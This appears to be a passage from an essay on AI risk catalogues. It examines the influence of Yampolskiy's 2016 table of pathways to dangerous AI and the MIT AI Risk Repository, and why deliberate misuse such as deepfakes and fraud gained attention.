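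A shared cause like this changes both the total and the best remedy. Imagine that a company is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each pathway has a 10% chance at a careless company and no chance at a careful one. Each pathway still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^8) ≈ 0.28.

Closing one pathway completely would reduce this from 28% to 26%, while halving the chance that the company is careless would reduce it to 14%. Someone working through the table one cell at a time might never consider the second measure, because the table has no cell for carelessness about safety in general.

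### Why misuse gained attention

The MIT database can't show whether authors wrote more about deliberate harm after 2016, because 93% of its documents date from after 2020 and almost none are early enough for comparison. The MIT scheme can't have produced the 35% figure, since the coders recorded what each source had already written. The 2016 table clearly influenced the scheme, but it is hard to establish whether it also influenced those sources.

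Citations are a rough measure of the 2016 paper's reach. Google Scholar listed 138 by November 2025, or about 15 a year. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues had 225 after two years. Many people have probably seen the four columns in that overview or in the MIT repository without reading the original.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose authors included Yampolskiy and Amodei, is a plausible alternative influence. It isn't entirely separate from the table, since Yampolskiy worked on both. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the table but not the report.

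Actual abuse is another explanation, since someone writing a catalogue in 2023 or later could think of deepfakes without consulting a theoretical table. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, the intentional share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation, while the share due to a lack of capability or reliability fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video, whose numbers have increased sharply since 2022, now account for around half of the reported incidents.

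This evidence is limited because people submit incidents voluntarily, and they are probably more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a program that sorts invoices badly. The share of intentional incidents could also rise because reporters lost interest in ordinary failures. The share of intentional risks in the MIT collection stayed at 35% while the share of intentional incidents rose, although this may be because some of the documents the team added were several years old.

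Abuse explains the pattern in the catalogues better than Yampolskiy's table does. Authors wrote far more about people who misuse existing systems than about people who build or corrupt AI to do harm, who would have been the main subject if authors had followed Yampolskiy's ranking. Most of the intentional incidents also involve misuse of existing systems.
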